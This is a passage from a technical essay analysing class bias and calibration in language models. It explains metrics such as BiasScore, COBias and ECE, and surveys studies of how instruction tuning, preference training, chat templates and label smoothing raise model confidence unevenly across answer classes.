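They infer from this and the higher BiasScore (less even average probabilities) that size and tuning make models more confident "on some classes, but not on others". The added confidence might go to correct answers in the classes a model prefers, to wrong answers in the remaining classes, or to both. They conclude that subtler forms of bias persist and cite a 2022 paper by Tal, Magar and Schwartz on gender bias.

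Whether the inference holds depends on what "confident" means. For two classes, let q(yes) be the average probability of "yes" on items where "yes" is correct, and q(no) the average probability of "no" on items where "no" is correct. The BiasScore formula then reduces to:

BiasScore = ½ × |q(yes) − q(no)|

A higher BiasScore on a two-class task therefore means that the probability of the correct answer differs more between the classes. If Reif and Schwartz use "confidence" to mean that probability, they are right about two-class tasks.

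Confidence in the usual sense is the probability of the answer the model chooses, right or wrong. Suppose a model has the same confidence c in every answer it gives, and the two classes are equally common. Then:

BiasScore = (2c − 1) × label-share distance

A hypothetical base model has class accuracies of 0.90 and 0.30. Its label-share distance is half the gap, 0.30. If its confidence is always 0.63, its BiasScore is 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078. After tuning, the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.50, the distance is 0.20 and the confidence is always 0.85, so BiasScore rises to 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, while RSD falls from 0.50 to 0.29. These BiasScores almost exactly match those of Llama-2 7B base and chat, yet the hypothetical model is equally confident in both answers before and after tuning. As with the shop's classifier, a general rise in confidence is enough to raise BiasScore.

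As in the earlier example, the tuned model's "yes" answers are right 64% of the time and its "no" answers 83% of the time. Its confidence of 0.85 in both is therefore about right for "no" but much too high for "yes". So the worry behind the inference is reasonable, but testing it requires comparing confidence with accuracy for each class, which Reif and Schwartz did not do.

### Chance, familiar tasks and mixed training

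How much the small sample adds to BiasScore by chance depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model has no preference, is certain of every answer and is right half the time on two classes of 16 items each. Its probabilities of "yes" are all 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average over 32 items has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √32 = 0.088, and its typical distance from one half is 0.8 times that, or about 0.07. For a less confident model whose probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.1, that distance is about 0.014. Reif and Schwartz do not report these baselines, which follow from the size of their sample.

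The difference between the two baselines is 0.056, and the rise from Llama-2 7B base to chat was 0.064. Chance could produce nearly the whole rise if the base model were very hesitant, the chat model were fully certain and neither had any preference. That case is unlikely, and chance adds much less when a model has a real preference. For a fully certain model with a true BiasScore of 0.10, it adds only about 0.01. BiasScore was also twice as high for the chat model's worst demonstrations as for its best. Noise in the 32 items used for BiasScore would not produce this link, because performance is measured on separate items. Chance probably exaggerates a real rise, and it matters most for models with low scores, such as Mistral.

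Reif and Schwartz point out another weakness in the Llama-2 comparison. Meta began tuning the chat models on Flan, and about 20% of Flan comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, so the chat models had probably seen some of the tasks and perhaps some of the test items. That exposure would tend to raise their accuracy and lower their RSD, so tuning may help less on unfamiliar tasks, but its effect on BiasScore is harder to predict because a model may be very confident on items it has memorized. Meta also gave the chat models preference training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

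### Newer models often answer more evenly

Bhatt and Ivanova compared 12 newer models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each family, both in base and tuned versions, with sizes ranging from 3B to 70B parameters. The ten balanced test sets covered yes/no questions, three-way judgements about pairs of sentences, and multiple-choice exams. The larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than the smaller ones, as did the tuned versions compared with the base versions.

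With an instruction and two demonstrations in the prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Llama3.1-8B had a lower label-share distance than the base model on all ten datasets. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. On SNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, the distance fell only from 0.333 to 0.305. The base model never used the "contradiction" label on that dataset.

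For the four yes/no datasets, one can also work out the class accuracies and RSD, because the classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Class accuracies, base | Class accuracies, tuned | RSD, base | RSD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH (sums) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 95%, 54% | 95%, 63% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| bAbI (reading) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 100%, 18% | 100%, 74% | 0.69 | 0.15 |
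| COMPS (properties of things) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 98%, 61% | 90%, 83% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 0.31 | 0.12 | 96%, 35% | 87%, 63% | 0.46 | 0.16 |

On COMPS and EWoK, tuning lowered accuracy on the class where the base model had been most accurate. The tuned model gave the answer the base model had favoured less often, so it correctly answered fewer of the items where that answer was right and many more of the items where it was wrong.

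These results agree with Reif and Schwartz on RSD and do not contradict them on BiasScore. Bhatt and Ivanova's measure, which they describe as a simplified version of BiasScore, counts answers instead of averaging probabilities. On EWoK the distance fell from 0.305 to 0.122, but BiasScore would have risen from 0.06 to 0.11 if the base model had a confidence of 0.60 in every answer and the tuned model 0.95. Those two confidences are invented. Bhatt and Ivanova do not report average probabilities, so whether BiasScore rose or fell in their models is unknown.

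Wang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Generation*, computed BiasScore for newer models on nearly the same set of tasks, with eight demonstrations. Before any correction, Alibaba's Qwen2-7b had an RSD of 0.51 and a BiasScore of 0.122. A model they call "Llama3-7b", presumably the 8B version of Llama 3, had an RSD of 0.56 and a BiasScore of 0.098. Both newer models have lower RSD but higher BiasScore than Llama-2 7B base, the same divergence seen with tuning. But both do worse on both measures than Mistral 7B base did in the 2024 experiment, so newer models are not always more even. Wang and Liu do not compare base with tuned versions or small with large models, so their figures cannot show what caused the difference.

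Tuning does not always make the answers more even either. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words, including arbitrary ones such as "circle" and "square" for sorting film reviews by sentiment. They counted a pair as collapsed when one word took at least 80% of the answers, which on their balanced data means a label-share distance of at least 0.3.

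One of Guo and Yuan's comparisons isolates chat tuning. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight balanced demonstrations, its base and tuned versions each collapsed on 14 of the 20 pairs, though not the same 14. Among ordinary language models, the tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs that Guo and Yuan could score, and the base model Qwen3.5-9B collapsed on 7 of 20. These two models differ in much more than tuning.

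The rates may not apply to everyday use. The prompts contained no instruction, only sentences followed by "Answer:" and a label word, so a model had to work out from eight examples that "circle" stood for a positive review. Even with the natural labels "positive" and "negative", Llama-3 answered "positive" 91% of the time, which is surprising because much older models do well on this simple sentiment task. A clear instruction might have prevented some of this skew.

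### Class gaps from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

COBias, the average accuracy gap between pairs of classes, is another way to compare models of different sizes. Lin and You measured it on seven datasets with one randomly chosen demonstration in the prompt, and averaged the results over three such choices. Lin and colleagues later added Llama-2-70B. GPT-2-XL is an OpenAI model from 2019. All figures are percentages.

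| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 38.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 56.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 59.4 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 66.4 | 31.8 |

Accuracy rises at every step, but COBias does not always fall. Lin and You conclude that unequal class accuracy persists as models grow, and point to two biomedical datasets on which the 13B model had larger gaps than the 7B model. However, the rise in COBias from 37.2 to 40.5 is small compared with the effect of the demonstration. On AGNews, where COBias doubled from 14 to 28, the 13B model's score had a standard deviation of 16 points over the three draws.

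The 70B model had clearly smaller gaps than the 13B model on five of the seven datasets. On the other two, the gaps didn't shrink. One of these is PubMedQA, which asks medical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Accuracy there rose from 55% to 75%, but COBias stayed at about 61. A model with a lower COBias can still be unusable as a classifier. On the drug-interaction test, the 70B model reduced COBias from 46 to 36 but got only 9% of the items right, because it hardly ever answered "Negative", which is correct for most of them.

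Giving Llama-2-13B one demonstration for each class reduced COBias more than moving to the 70B model with a single random demonstration. The 13B model's COBias was 40.5 with one random demonstration, 39.2 with five, and 25.6 with one for each class. Random draws often leave some classes out, especially on DBpedia, which has 14 classes. Reif and Schwartz also found this kind of severe imbalance harmful.

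## Why training raises confidence and why the rise can be uneven

A general rise in confidence can by itself raise BiasScore, as the earlier examples showed. On multiple-choice exams, tuned models are far more confident than their base versions, with little gain in accuracy. On tasks like sorting messages, the evidence is mixed and depends partly on how researchers convert token probabilities into a confidence score.

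### Base and tuned versions of the same model

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Each pair is a base model and its released instruct version. They ran each instruct version with and without its chat template, the text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant.

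| | Mean accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and tripled ECE, adding 13.1 percentage points (the paper writes this as 13.1%). The template added another 2.7 points of ECE. Both steps made calibration worse in all six models, and tuning accounts for about five sixths of the total rise in ECE.

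Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the values look like ordinary ECE for the chosen answer. With the template, the tuned Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.42. A model with that accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an ordinary ECE of 0.42, but an ECE of only 0.21 over all four options.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question.

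| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

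Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the rise in ECE comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

These comparisons cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models using only example answers. On a version of MMLU in 42 languages, tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 33% to 37% and its ECE from 0.05 to 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.07. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. Instruction tuning alone can therefore raise confidence on questions it has not helped the model to answer. The one exception was Mistral-7B on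 a multilingual MMLU-Pro, where it gained 4 to 7 points of accuracy and its ECE fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

The same pattern appears when models answer in their own words. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave 38 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the tuned version gave 596. ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Some of this increase is due to lower accuracy, since accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, and a drop of that size could add about 0.10 to the ECE of an overconfident model.

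### Are larger models better calibrated?

Among the tuned Gemma models in the table, ECE falls with size, from 0.66 to 0.48, apparently because accuracy rises from 14% to 48% and not because the larger models are less confident. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. For the four models, the sums are 0.80, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.96. If a model is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit on its average confidence.

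For the tuned Qwen2.5 models, ECE does not fall steadily with size, and the sums rise from 0.61 to 0.88. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the larger tuned model of each family has the lower ECE, but the sums again barely change. They are 0.86 and 0.90 for the two Llama models, 0.97 for both Qwen models, and about 1 for both Gemma models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that this problem is widespread. Across 40 comparisons between models, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE. They then compared models at equal accuracy, either by keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, or by reweighting the answers. For example, if one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, each right answer from the first counts 0.75 and each wrong one counts 2. With such controls,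 the ranking of small against large models reversed in between 0% and 53% of cases, depending on the measure and the source of the confidence.

Raw ECE is the right measure for deciding whether to trust a particular model on a particular task, because the reason confidence and accuracy agree doesn't matter there. It is a poor measure of how model size affects confidence. Accuracy can't explain the effect of tuning, though. In the MMLU tests, the tuned models were more accurate, which should have lowered their ECE, but it tripled.

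Stated confidence is similarly insensitive to accuracy. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six tuned models short factual questions with four answer options. Accuracy ranged from 44% for a small Llama model to 73% for GPT-4o, but the sum of accuracy and ECE was between 0.77 and 0.82 for every model. GPT-4o had by far the lowest ECE, 0.037, largely because its accuracy was close to the confidence all the models tended to state.

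Overconfidence depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were mostly underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, their stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance was under 10%. A general rise in confidence would do less harm on easy tasks than on hard ones, and would help where a model starts out underconfident.

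### Classification tasks and the scoring rule

The clearest exceptions to the harm from tuning come from a task much like the shop's. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, which the models had to sort into 60 intents such as setting an alarm or playing music. In five of eight pairs the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version. In the other three it was lower:

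| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The two Qwen results are large and give good reason not to assume that a tuned classifier is badly calibrated, but they are hard to compare with the exam results. The models wrote their answers freely, and their confidence was the product of the probabilities of all the tokens they wrote. Since every extra token lowers that product, the base models may have started out underconfident, in which case higher confidence would improve their calibration. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so the published values can't show whether this happened.

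Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, show how much the scoring method affects calibration. They had three 7B models sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five roles, such as "METHODS" and "CONCLUSIONS", whose names take three to five tokens. They scored each label first by the product of its token probabilities and then by their geometric mean, and tested two prompts and three levels of numerical precision. The table averages ECE over the six combinations of prompt and precision.

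| Model | ECE with product | ECE with geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 0.237 | 0.096 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.290 |

Rasmussen and Qin stress the reversal between the instruct model and BioMistral, a model with extra training on biomedical papers. BioMistral descends from an older instruct model, which makes the comparison awkward. But their figures also contain a reversal between the base and instruct versions of the same Mistral model. The base model has the lower ECE in all six combinations with the product, while the instruct model has the lower ECE in all six with the geometric mean.

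The likely reason is that taking the geometric mean divides the logarithm of each label's score by its number of tokens, here three to five, which brings the labels' scores closer together and so lowers confidence. Rasmussen and Qin also calculated how much the log scores from the product would have to be divided by to calibrate them. The factor was 2.2 to 4.6 for the instruct model, close to the three to five used by the geometric mean, but only 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral, so the geometric mean overcorrects BioMistral's scores. They did not repeat this calculation for the geometric mean, so the reversal might disappear if each model had its own correction.

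The two scoring rules are identical for one-token labels such as "yes" and "no", but when labels are longer, a claim that tuning harmed calibration is incomplete without the scoring rule used.

### Training towards a single correct answer

Instruction tuning raises the probability the model gives to each token in an example answer. The target is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the example's token. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. It reaches zero only at p = 1, so raising p still lowers the loss when the model is already confident.

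This does not make overconfidence inevitable. Suppose a model cannot tell ten messages apart and seven of them are complaints. It must give all ten the same probability p of "yes", so its average loss is:

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated. The model can become overconfident if it has enough capacity to memorise the ten messages one by one, or if high confidence that was justified on the tuning examples carries over to harder tasks.

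Experiments that tune a model directly on a classification task support this distinction. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) started from a model that gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. Supervised training on the correct decisions improved its calibration, even on data unlike the training data. Training on targets of 1 and 0 can therefore reduce overconfidence as well as cause it. The effect probably depends on how closely the tuning examples resemble the later task, and general instruction data rarely resemble a task such as sorting complaints.

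Label smoothing can test the role of the targets. It takes a share β of the target from the right output and spreads it evenly over all K possible outputs, so the right output has a target of 1 − β + β/K instead of 1, and every other output has β/K instead of 0. With two outputs and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the right answer odds of 19 to 1, and higher odds increase the loss.

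Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned each of their models with and without label smoothing. For Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes, smoothing with a β of 0.1 cut the expected calibration error (ECE) after tuning from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's, and accuracy stayed at 37%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the ECE from 0.071 to 0.032. Since the data were the same, this is good evidence that extreme targets cause part of the rise in confidence.

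It is less clear how smoothing has this effect on a fixed set of answers. A language model's outputs are its whole vocabulary, say 100,000 tokens. With β = 0.1, each wrong token gets a target of one in a million. If "yes" is correct, the loss is therefore lowest when "yes" is about 900,000 times as probable as "no", which hardly limits the model's confidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) proves that smoothing works approximately as a penalty on the average distance between the highest logit (a token's raw score, before conversion to a probability) and all the others. The distance between "yes" and "no" is only one of 100,000 in that average, so smoothing probably lowers confidence in "yes" and "no" indirectly, by shrinking the model's scores in general.

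Huang, Lu and Zeng also found that smoothing clearly helped an 8B Llama 3 model but helped the 3B and 1B versions much less. They attribute this to the combination of a narrow network and a large vocabulary, which limits how far a small model can concentrate its probabilities. The large benefit for Gemma2-2B suggests that the number of parameters alone does not determine how much smoothing helps.

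### Less varied internal features

A second explanation from Huang, Lu and Zeng concerns features, the internal quantities from which a model computes its scores. It relies on a theorem by Oh and colleagues that sets an upper limit on a model's calibration error on data unlike its training data. The limit contains the term d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, which is small when some features nearly duplicate others.

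For two standardised features with correlation r, σ is 1 − r. The term is 2 if the features are uncorrelated, 4 if r = 0.5 and 20 if r = 0.9. Earlier research found that fine-tuning makes features less varied, which loosens the bound on the error.

This is the weakest of the explanations. A looser upper limit allows a larger error but doesn't imply one. The theorem also assumes that the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and that each pair of features follows a normal distribution. Real language models may not satisfy either assumption. The argument also doesn't explain why the error should nearly always be overconfidence.

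### Preference training and rewards

Preference training gives a more direct route to overconfidence. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each training example is a question with a preferred and a rejected answer. The loss for one pair is:

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, and β is now a constant that the developer chooses, often 0.1 or less. *The Alignment Paradox* points out that the loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes. The pressure to increase Δ weakens as Δ grows but never reaches zero.

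As with the supervised loss, the examples can disagree. Seven of the ten indistinguishable messages are complaints, so if the correct label is the preferred answer, "yes" is preferred in seven pairs and "no" in three. The average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.7, which means βΔ = 0.85. With β = 0.05, Δ is 17, so a model that began at even odds would end up practically certain of "yes", although only 70% of the messages are complaints. The supervised optimum is log-odds of 0.85. DPO's optimum is larger by a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here and 10 for β = 0.1. Real training runs usually stop well before the optimum, but they move towards it.

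*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes close to a direct test. It compares different ways of training the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data, including on classification tasks such as AGNews. DPO used the correct label as the preferred answer and a random wrong label as the rejected one, with β = 0.05. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, whereas DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

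Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers "yes" to the ten messages with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty even where the evidence is weak. This fits the results of *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, where a reinforcement method called GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised training but left nearly all confidences close to 1.

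Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the outcome preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model trained on their choices may favour it far more than 70% of the time. They argue that this tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The four preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. But they picked these models for their poor calibration, and they note that Meta's own tuned Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

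*The Alignment Paradox* followed Mistral-7B through ten passes of DPO over the same data. From the first pass to the tenth, the gap between the two highest logits grew from 3.6 to 4.5 and ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, which accounts for up to 0.05 of the rise in ECE. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth under DPO, so the pressure in the loss does not always have a visible effect.

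Other proposed causes have less to do with the loss. *BaseCal* (2026) lists overlap between the tuning data and the original training text, loss of earlier knowledge during tuning, and reward models that score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess. This incentive matters less for a classifier, which usually has to choose a class anyway.

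### The chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the template raises confidence because models overrate answers that appear as their own. They gave tuned models a question with an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The probability of "true" was 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When the models expressed their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points.

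The experiment concerns answers that were already written, so it does not directly explain why a template raises the probability of a first "A" or "yes". The template's effect is also less consistent than that of tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration by the probability of "true", the template improved calibration in three of the six tuned models, while tuning worsened it in all six, with or without the template.

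*The Alignment Paradox* likewise attributes most of the overconfidence to training, but its counts of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 are evidence against this.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Share of the rise without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

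Without the template, at most about half of the increase remains. This need not contradict the MMLU results, where training accounted for five sixths of the rise in ECE. The number of confidences above 0.95 can jump when many move from just below that threshold to just above it, and a template may affect free-text answers differently from single letters. Anyone comparing a base model with a tuned one should test the tuned model with and without the template.

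### From a uniform rise to uneven confidence

All these causes can raise confidence in every answer class, but they can still leave a two-class model with uneven probabilities if it slightly favored one class to begin with.

Suppose a base model is asked whether each message is a complaint, and its log-odds of "yes" are 0.3 on every complaint and −0.1 on every other message. It answers "yes" when the log-odds are positive and "no" when they are negative, so all its answers are right. Each value is the sum of a signal of 0.2 towards the right answer and a tilt of 0.1 towards "yes" (0.2 + 0.1 and −0.2 + 0.1). Training then multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor.

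| Factor | Probability of "yes" on complaints | Probability of "no" on other messages | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

A factor of 10 changes no answers, but it raises the probability of the right answer to 0.95 for one class and 0.73 for the other. BiasScore more than quadruples because the factor enlarges the tilt along with the signal. If training had raised only the signal, from 0.2 to 2, and left the tilt at 0.1, the probabilities would have been 0.89 and 0.87, and BiasScore would have fallen to 0.011.

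BiasScore peaks at a factor of about 8 and then declines. As the factor grows without limit, both probabilities approach 1 and BiasScore approaches zero, because every answer here is right. If the errors were unequal, BiasScore would approach the label-share distance, as with the shop's trained classifier.

The model in this example is underconfident throughout, since it makes no mistakes. To see overconfidence, suppose instead that a model's log-odds are 0.3 whenever it answers "yes" and −0.1 whenever it answers "no", and that it is calibrated, so 57% of its "yes" answers and 52% of its "no" answers are right. Multiplying the log-odds by 10 raises its confidence to 0.95 for "yes" and 0.73 for "no" without improving its accuracy, so it is now overconfident by 0.38 on "yes" answers and 0.21 on "no" answers. As the factor grows without limit, both confidences approach 1, and overconfidence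 approaches 0.43 on "yes" answers and 0.48 on "no" answers. Which class is more overconfident therefore depends on how much training scales up the log-odds.

Factors of this size are plausible. On GPQA, which has four options, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, such a rise on a typical question multiplies the differences between log scores by nearly five.

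Sharpening may partly explain why BiasScore was higher in Reif and Schwartz's tuned models. It cannot fully explain the rise, because those models also gave better answers, which sharpening alone cannot achieve. Averages over many tasks cannot show how much of the rise sharpening explains.

A direct test would record each item's log-odds in the base and tuned models, using the same prompt without a chat template. Under pure sharpening, plotting the tuned model's log-odds against the base model's would give a straight line through the origin, with the same slope for both classes. One could then multiply the base model's log-odds by that slope and recompute its BiasScore. If the result matched the tuned model's BiasScore, sharpening would be enough to explain the rise. If the line missed the origin, training would also have added a preference. If the slope differed between classes, training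 would have raised confidence more in one class than in the other.

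## Whether confidence is justified class by class

To test whether confidence is justified for each class, one can group items by the class the model chose, or look at the probability the model assigns to one class across all items. Several studies of safety and gender bias instead group items by their true class, which mostly measures something else.

### Three ways to split calibration

Suppose the shop looks only at messages the model called complaints with confidence 0.9. If the confidence is justified, 90% of them are complaints. This split by predicted class compares confidence with precision. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue for it using the example of a patient who is told they have a certain disease with probability 0.6. Ordinary calibration requires only that 60% of all diagnoses made with that confidence are right, whatever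 the disease. In their example, a model gives two diagnoses equally often, always with confidence 0.6. One is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. The ECE is zero, but after splitting by diagnosis the error is 0.4.

A milder version appeared in ResNet-50, a network that sorted photos into ten classes. Among predictions made with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence matched overall accuracy, but predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%.

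Class-wise calibration error uses the probability given to one class over all items, including those where the model chose a different class. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, give the standard formula. One sorts the items into groups by their probability of class c and computes:

Class-wise error for c = Σ (group's share of all items) × |share of the group truly in c − group's average probability of c|

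In the shop's table of ten messages, the probability of "yes" takes four values. Two of the three messages at 0.9 are complaints, as is one of the three at 0.6. The two messages at 0.4 and the two at 0.1 are not complaints. The error is 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.25, five times the ordinary ECE of 0.05.

With two classes, "yes" and "no" always have the same class-wise error, because each probability and each share is one minus the other. Class-wise error then measures the same thing as the split by predicted class, since the class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted one. With more classes, the two measures can differ. A probability of 0.4 for "Sports" may or may not be the highest, and class-wise error groups both cases together. Class-wise error is the better measure for someone who uses the probabilities directly, such as to forward every message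 with at least a 20% chance of being a complaint.

The remaining option is to split by true class, which compares the model's confidence on actual complaints with its accuracy on them.

### Why the split by true class misleads

Suppose a model is asked whether each of 200 messages is a complaint. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on 150 messages, of which 90 are complaints, and 0.2 on the other 50, of which 10 are complaints. The model is perfectly calibrated on these messages because each probability matches the share that are complaints. Here are the same messages sorted by whether they are complaints.

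| Truth | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Confidence | Messages | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | 90 | right |
| yes | 0.2 | no | 0.8 | 10 | wrong |
| no | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | 60 | wrong |
| no | 0.2 | no | 0.8 | 40 | right |

ECE on complaints = 0.9 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.1 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.44

ECE on other messages = 0.6 × |0 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |1 − 0.8| = 0.44

The split uses the true labels, which the model doesn't have. Among messages that are all complaints, only a "yes" probability of 1 would count as calibrated. The error in this example is the average probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which is high whenever messages are hard to classify.

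The split can also make a bad classifier look good. A rule that answers "yes" to everything with confidence 0.99 has an error of 0.01 on complaints, even if half its answers overall are wrong.

*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) reports error by true class and by predicted class for six open models. The models gave probabilities to "he" and "she" (or "him" and "her") in template sentences about occupations, and the "true" answer was the pronoun that human annotators found more stereotypical. On the WinoBias dataset, all six models have a higher error for female pronouns when the results are split by true class, but four of the six have a higher error for male pronouns when they are split by predicted class.

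Gemma-2-9B is the extreme case. Its errors are 0.067 for male and 0.895 for female pronouns when grouped by true class, but 0.438 and 0.156 when grouped by predicted class. The model probably gave the male pronoun a probability of around 0.9 in nearly every sentence, although it agreed with the annotators only about half the time, which would explain the difference. Sabir and colleagues conclude from the true-class figures that models are generally less reliable with female pronouns. For Gemma, a more accurate conclusion is that it overuses male pronouns and is far too confident in them.

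They also state that class-wise error equals ordinary ECE when there are two classes. This is true if ECE is computed from the probability of one fixed class, but not if it uses the confidence in the chosen answer, as the ten messages show.

### What BiasScore implies about calibration

BiasScore ignores whether answers are right, but on balanced data it still sets a minimum for class-wise error. Each of the K classes then makes up 1/K of the items. Gaps in different groups can cancel in the overall average but not in class-wise error, which adds up their absolute values. The class-wise error for c is therefore at least |p̄ − 1/K|, where p̄ is the average probability of c. Adding this up over the classes and halving it gives:

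BiasScore ≤ ½ × Σ class-wise error for c

With two classes, BiasScore can't be larger than the class-wise error. On a balanced two-class task, the average scores of 0.077 for Llama-2 7B base and 0.141 for Llama-2 7B chat would therefore mean class-wise errors at least that large. Tuning raised the minimum possible error, but this doesn't prove that it raised the error itself.

A model can have a BiasScore of zero and still be miscalibrated. For example, a model that is certain of every answer but wrong on half of each class has a BiasScore of zero and a class-wise error of 0.5. A small positive score from 32 items may be due to chance.

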